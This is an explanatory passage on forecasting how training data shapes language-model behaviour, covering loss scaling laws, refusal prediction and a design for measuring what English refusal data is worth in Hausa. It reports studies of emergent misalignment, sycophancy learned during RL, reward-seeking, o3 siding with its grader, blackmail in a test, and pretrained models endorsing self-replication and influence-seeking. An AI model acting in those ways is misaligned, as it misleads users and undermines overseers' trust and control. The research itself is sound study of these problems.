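Here L_0 and L_1 are the two models' losses, each on its own dataset, and E_0 and E_1 are the floors. Only K and κ have to be fitted to the pairs. The formula held for models trained with 20 times as much computation as those used to fit it. With the formula, a developer who already has a scaling law for one dataset can predict losses on a new dataset by training eight models on it, almost as accurately as by training 88 without the formula.

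A similar formula predicts the loss on a test set from the training loss. For models trained on ordinary text and tested on code, κ is above one, so each further improvement on text brings a smaller improvement on code. The floor can also be much higher than for a model trained directly on the target domain, which limits how much the source data can be worth. For example, if training on English alone could never bring the Hausa loss below 2.0, then under the invented Hausa law, L = 1.5 + 20 · D^(−0.5), no amount of English would be worth more than 1,600 units of Hausa.

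Predicting test scores from loss takes another step. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) first predicted the loss on MMLU exam questions from the amount of training computation, then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The curve also predicted the accuracy of other developers' models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. But how regularly the loss fell with more computation depended heavily on the question format.

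| How the model answers | Variation in loss explained by scale (R²) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the chosen option | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Text of the answer, with no list of options | 0.68 | 57.7% |
| Letter and text together | 0.61 | 81.3% |

Researchers have disagreed about whether test scores improve smoothly with scale, and Held and colleagues think choices such as the test's format explain most of the disagreement. So loss can be a good guide to what a model knows if the format is suitable.

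Refusals are harder to predict than loss because they can change abruptly. For example, a model might have two ways to begin its answer to a harmful request, a refusal or an offer of help, and always choose the more probable one. If training raises the probability of refusal from 0.30 to 0.45, the loss on the refusal falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but the model still helps. If training then raises it to 0.55, the loss falls only to 0.60, but the model now refuses. The refusal rate over many requests changes more smoothly, but the shape of its curve still depends on how close the model is to refusing each request, which the average loss doesn't show.

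### Training loss and misbehaviour elsewhere

The best evidence that loss can predict behaviour comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and some Phi-4 models on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment on unrelated questions rose logarithmically as the loss on the narrow data fell.

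They also tried five learning-rate schedules on the financial data, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference. The largest gap between runs shrank as they sampled more answers, which suggests it was mostly noise. For one model and one dataset, training loss may therefore be a useful guide to how far misbehaviour has spread.

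Loss is a poorer guide for comparing datasets. On some datasets, loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so there was little variation to predict from. In another test, the researchers trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Because each set has its own lowest achievable loss, comparing the two losses doesn't show which set does more harm.

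The average also hides large differences between questions, whose harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training explained 20% to 50% of this variation. Two tests with different questions could therefore give different exchange rates for the same data.

The experiments measured how misbehaviour spreads, not how safety training does. They also used only one kind of fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trainable parameters to the model. Nobody has shown that a model's loss on refusals in English predicts whether it will refuse in Hausa. In the Tülu 3 mixtures, a model's safety score rose by five points while its loss on safety data barely changed, so loss may be a poor guide to behaviour.

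### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

An average can improve steadily while the groups within it move apart. To study this, Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three pretraining datasets and fitted a law to the ratio of two losses:

G(F) = L_group(F) / L_reference(F) = γ · F^Δβ

F is the amount of training computation, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the group starts with the higher loss, a negative Δβ means the gap is closing.

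Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. On one dataset, a hundredfold increase in computation cut the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61 and on science and maths questions from 2.45 to 1.56. The ratio of humanities loss to science and maths loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which implies a Δβ of about −0.05. Extending the law to ten times more computation gives a ratio of 0.92, which would make the loss lower on humanities questions than on science and maths questions. That could happen, but the forecast deserves little trust because a power law cannot level off at a ratio of 1.

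More computation narrowed some gaps between varieties of English and widened others. With each tenfold increase, models' predictions of Canadian English improved by 0.3% to 0.5% relative to American English, while their predictions of Nigerian English fell another 0.3% to 0.8% behind. On one dataset, small models predicted Nigerian English better than Singaporean English but larger models predicted it worse, so a developer who looked only at the small models would have collected data for the wrong variety.

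Model size seems to cause most of these shifts. When the researchers enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps changed in much the same way. When they gave a model with 40 million parameters more text, all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost constant. An exchange rate measured on a small model may therefore hold better when the amount of data increases than when the model gets bigger.

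The researchers also measured the probability the models gave to risky answers to questions written by Anthropic's models. As computation grew, the models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. Their endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. A single score for AI risk would average these opposite trends. The models had only been pretrained and were responding to written statements, so the trends may not apply to agents.

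Safety can also depend on whom an attack targets. *The Selective Safety Trap* tested models with 44,000 adversarial prompts in two languages, balanced across 16 demographic groups. For identical kinds of attack, models' defense rates varied by up to 33% between groups. Models protected groups prominent in American debate, such as LGBTQIA+ people, much better than people with disabilities.

The differences grew with model size, which could mean that larger models protect disabled people less well, or only that protection improved faster for other groups. Either way, a developer who measured an exchange rate on requests about one group could greatly overestimate how much the same data helps protect another.

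Even for one group and one language, safety has several parts. In the Arabic experiments, raising the share of refusals in the training mixture made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The 4,000 general safety examples improved privacy less than 50 targeted ones did, but they may have helped on other tests.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

A model can look safe because training has damaged it. If it replies to a request for bomb instructions with the letter "B", it hasn't fulfilled the request, so the reply counts as safe in the attack success rate. But the model hasn't learned to refuse, and it may start helping again once further training restores its ability to write.

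Safety measurements can also overstate harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions. After training on these questions, some models answered even harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after it was trained on the science questions.

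An exchange rate can depend on how incoherent replies are counted. Suppose a model trained on English refusals receives 500 harmful Hausa requests, fulfils 50, refuses 300 and replies incoherently to 150. In the earlier invented example, training on Hausa alone gives a violation rate of 20% with no examples and 10% with 100 examples.

| Incoherent replies count as | Violation rate | Worth of the English data |
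|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 100 Hausa examples |
| Nothing (left out) | 14.3% | 57 Hausa examples |
| Unsafe | 40% | Negative, with no Hausa equivalent |

None of these counts is satisfactory, and a developer would learn more from seeing all three. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of a model's answers alongside its safety scores, since incoherent text usually has high perplexity. They calculated it with GPT-2, an old and mostly English model, so a Hausa test would need a model that knows Hausa or people who speak it.

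Safety tests can disagree even when a model's answers are coherent. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on school maths problems, it gave fewer harmful answers on one safety test and more on another, so the maths data would have a positive exchange rate on the first test and a negative one on the second. Safety also often got worse during the first two passes over the training data and recovered later, so a developer who stopped early could reach the wrong conclusion about the data.

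### Which behaviours spread in reinforcement learning

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) offers a candidate theory of which behaviours spread in reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* likewise suggests, using a toy model, that more varied training can make reward-seeking prevail even when it is rare at the start.

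If the prediction is right, how much health conversations help with coding depends partly on what else the model is trained on. Honesty about limits might spread if it is rewarded in health, law and science, but it might not if a shortcut gets more reward in most of the other environments.

A separate study shows how selection can change a trait that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the following equation for the change in a trait's average level, T, over one training step:

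ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. E is an average over the model's answers before the step. The last term measures changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait, so it is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone. The formula is known in biology as the Price equation, which is used to describe natural selection.

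Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes those answers 1.4 times as likely and the rest 0.9 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 1.4 = 28%. The increase, 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, equals the covariance between whether an answer is flattering and the factor by which its probability changes. This can happen even if the reward had nothing to do with flattery, as long as flattering answers happened to receive more reward.

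Soubki and colleagues showed this with a small Qwen model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When 10% or 25% of the hints were right, the model ended training largely unaffected by wrong hints. When at least half were right, some runs learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones. This happened in one of three runs at 50%, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%.

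Training on correct answers made some models sycophantic, and repeated runs with the same share of correct hints ended very differently. A dose-response curve that plotted only the average of three such runs might not describe any of them.

The equation tracked the change in sycophancy to within 0.016, but it can describe a step only after it has happened, because ω depends on the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore present it as accounting and say that forecasts would need further assumptions.

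The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning, using two quantities measured beforehand: how common the behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The predicted change per batch is proportional to their product. A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers should therefore spread at first a hundred times more slowly than an equally rewarding one that appears in 10%. The developers compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and used the predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

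A very rare behaviour may not spread at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models on games in which a player sometimes has to abandon a familiar action that has stopped working. Reinforcement learning improved the models' decisions about when to switch. But when switching was made rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning reduced it further.

In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Rarity matters so much here because a rare behaviour is missing from most groups. If a behaviour appears in 10% of answers, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one example. If it appears in 0.1%, only 1.6% do. Over the 3,200 prompts that Samyani and Jozdien used to repeat OpenAI's experiment, about 2,600 groups would contain the more common behaviour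 and about 50 would contain the rarer one.

Source data could therefore be worth almost nothing until the model has a little target data, and a lot afterwards. For example, a few dozen Hausa refusals in supervised fine-tuning might make refusals common enough for later rewards to strengthen them. A smooth law fitted to runs without those refusals would not predict the jump in the source data's value.

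Separate runs can also give different results for no visible reason. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports two reinforcement learning runs with the same reward and settings, starting from separately trained copies of a small model. Accuracy on new problems stayed about the same in the first run but fell to 6% in the second. Results may not carry over between models either. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 with more reinforcement learning sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

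Reasoning ability seems easier to predict than behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that extrapolates from early training steps to the final model. The method made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of reasoning performance. A company could therefore forecast how good its model will be at maths without being able to predict how it will behave.

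### How to measure an exchange rate for behaviour

A developer can still measure what English refusals are worth in Hausa by training on several amounts of refusal data in each language, since two points can't show a curve's shape. The 28-fold advantage of Anthropic's advice data, for instance, came from matching a single amount of advice data with a single amount of scenario data.

The layout below adapts the earlier 75-run design to the developer's 100,000 English refusals and 200 Hausa ones. It takes 54 runs, with three random seeds for each combination.

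| Purpose | English refusals | Hausa refusals | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa curve | 0 | 0; 25; 50; 100; 200 | 15 |
| English curve | 2,000; 8,000; 32,000 | 0 | 9 |
| Both together | 2,000; 8,000; 32,000 | 50; 200 | 18 |
| Control with 2,000 or 32,000 extra harmless English examples | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Largest dose, held out | 100,000 | 0; 200 | 6 |

Every run should start from the same model and include the same ordinary helpful answers in both languages, which keep the model from learning to refuse everything. The control runs show how much of a change comes from extra English training of any kind.

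The same model or people should write the refusals in both languages, in a similar style and length. If one model wrote the English refusals and another wrote the Hausa ones, the exchange rate would partly measure the difference between the writers. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows how much the writer can matter. For some small sets of fine-tuning prompts, having a different model write the responses removed blackmail in a test, while deleting the prompts did not. Hausa speakers should also check the Hausa examples, because a model that writes good English may write poor Hausa.

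Each trained model then answers the same 500 harmful and 500 harmless Hausa requests, none of which appear in the training data. The developer counts harmful requests fulfilled, harmless requests refused and incoherent replies, and breaks the counts down by kind of harm and by the group targeted. The developer also uses a second set of harmful requests and a different judge to check whether the result depends on the test. Hausa speakers should also read a sample of the replies to check the judges.

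Before fitting any formula, the developer should plot every run and check that each measure moves steadily in one direction. When translation scores rise and fall, Isik and colleagues recommend comparing the best model so far with one that had no pretraining, instead of fitting a law to the results. If two of three seeds improve and the third gets much worse, the developer should report all three and run more.

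When the curves are steady, the developer can work out a separate exchange rate for each measure. Suppose Hausa data alone gives violation rates of 20% with no examples, 10% with 100 and 8.3% with 200, and English data alone gives 10% with 2,000 examples, 8.5% with 8,000 and 7.75% with 32,000. The 8,000 English examples are then worth about 190 Hausa ones, an exchange rate of 0.024. The 32,000 English examples give a lower violation rate than all 200 Hausa examples the developer has, so the developer can conclude only that they are worth more than 200, and would have to buy more Hausa examples to find out how much more.

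The developer should write down a prediction for the largest dose before training on it. In these invented results, each fourfold increase in English data brings half the improvement of the one before, so the fitted curve predicts a violation rate of about 7.4% with 100,000 examples. Three runs with rates close to that would support using the curve up to that size. If the rates were 12%, the developer should abandon the curve and rely on the doses already tested. The refusal rate on harmless requests needs its own prediction, because it might keep rising after violations have levelled off.

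If the experiment uses a smaller model than the developer plans to release, the developer can use nine more runs to check whether the rates carry over. These would train the larger model on no refusals, 8,000 English refusals or 200 Hausa refusals, again with three seeds for each. If the English data does better than the Hausa data in the small model but worse in the large one, the developer should measure the curves again at the larger size before buying anything.

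Reinforcement learning uses prompts and a scoring rubric instead of written refusals. The developer should first count how often the starting model refuses harmful Hausa requests. If it refuses in fewer than about one answer in a hundred, most groups of 16 answers will contain no refusal to reward. The developer should then train the model on some supervised Hausa examples before reinforcement learning, and the experiment should vary their number as well.
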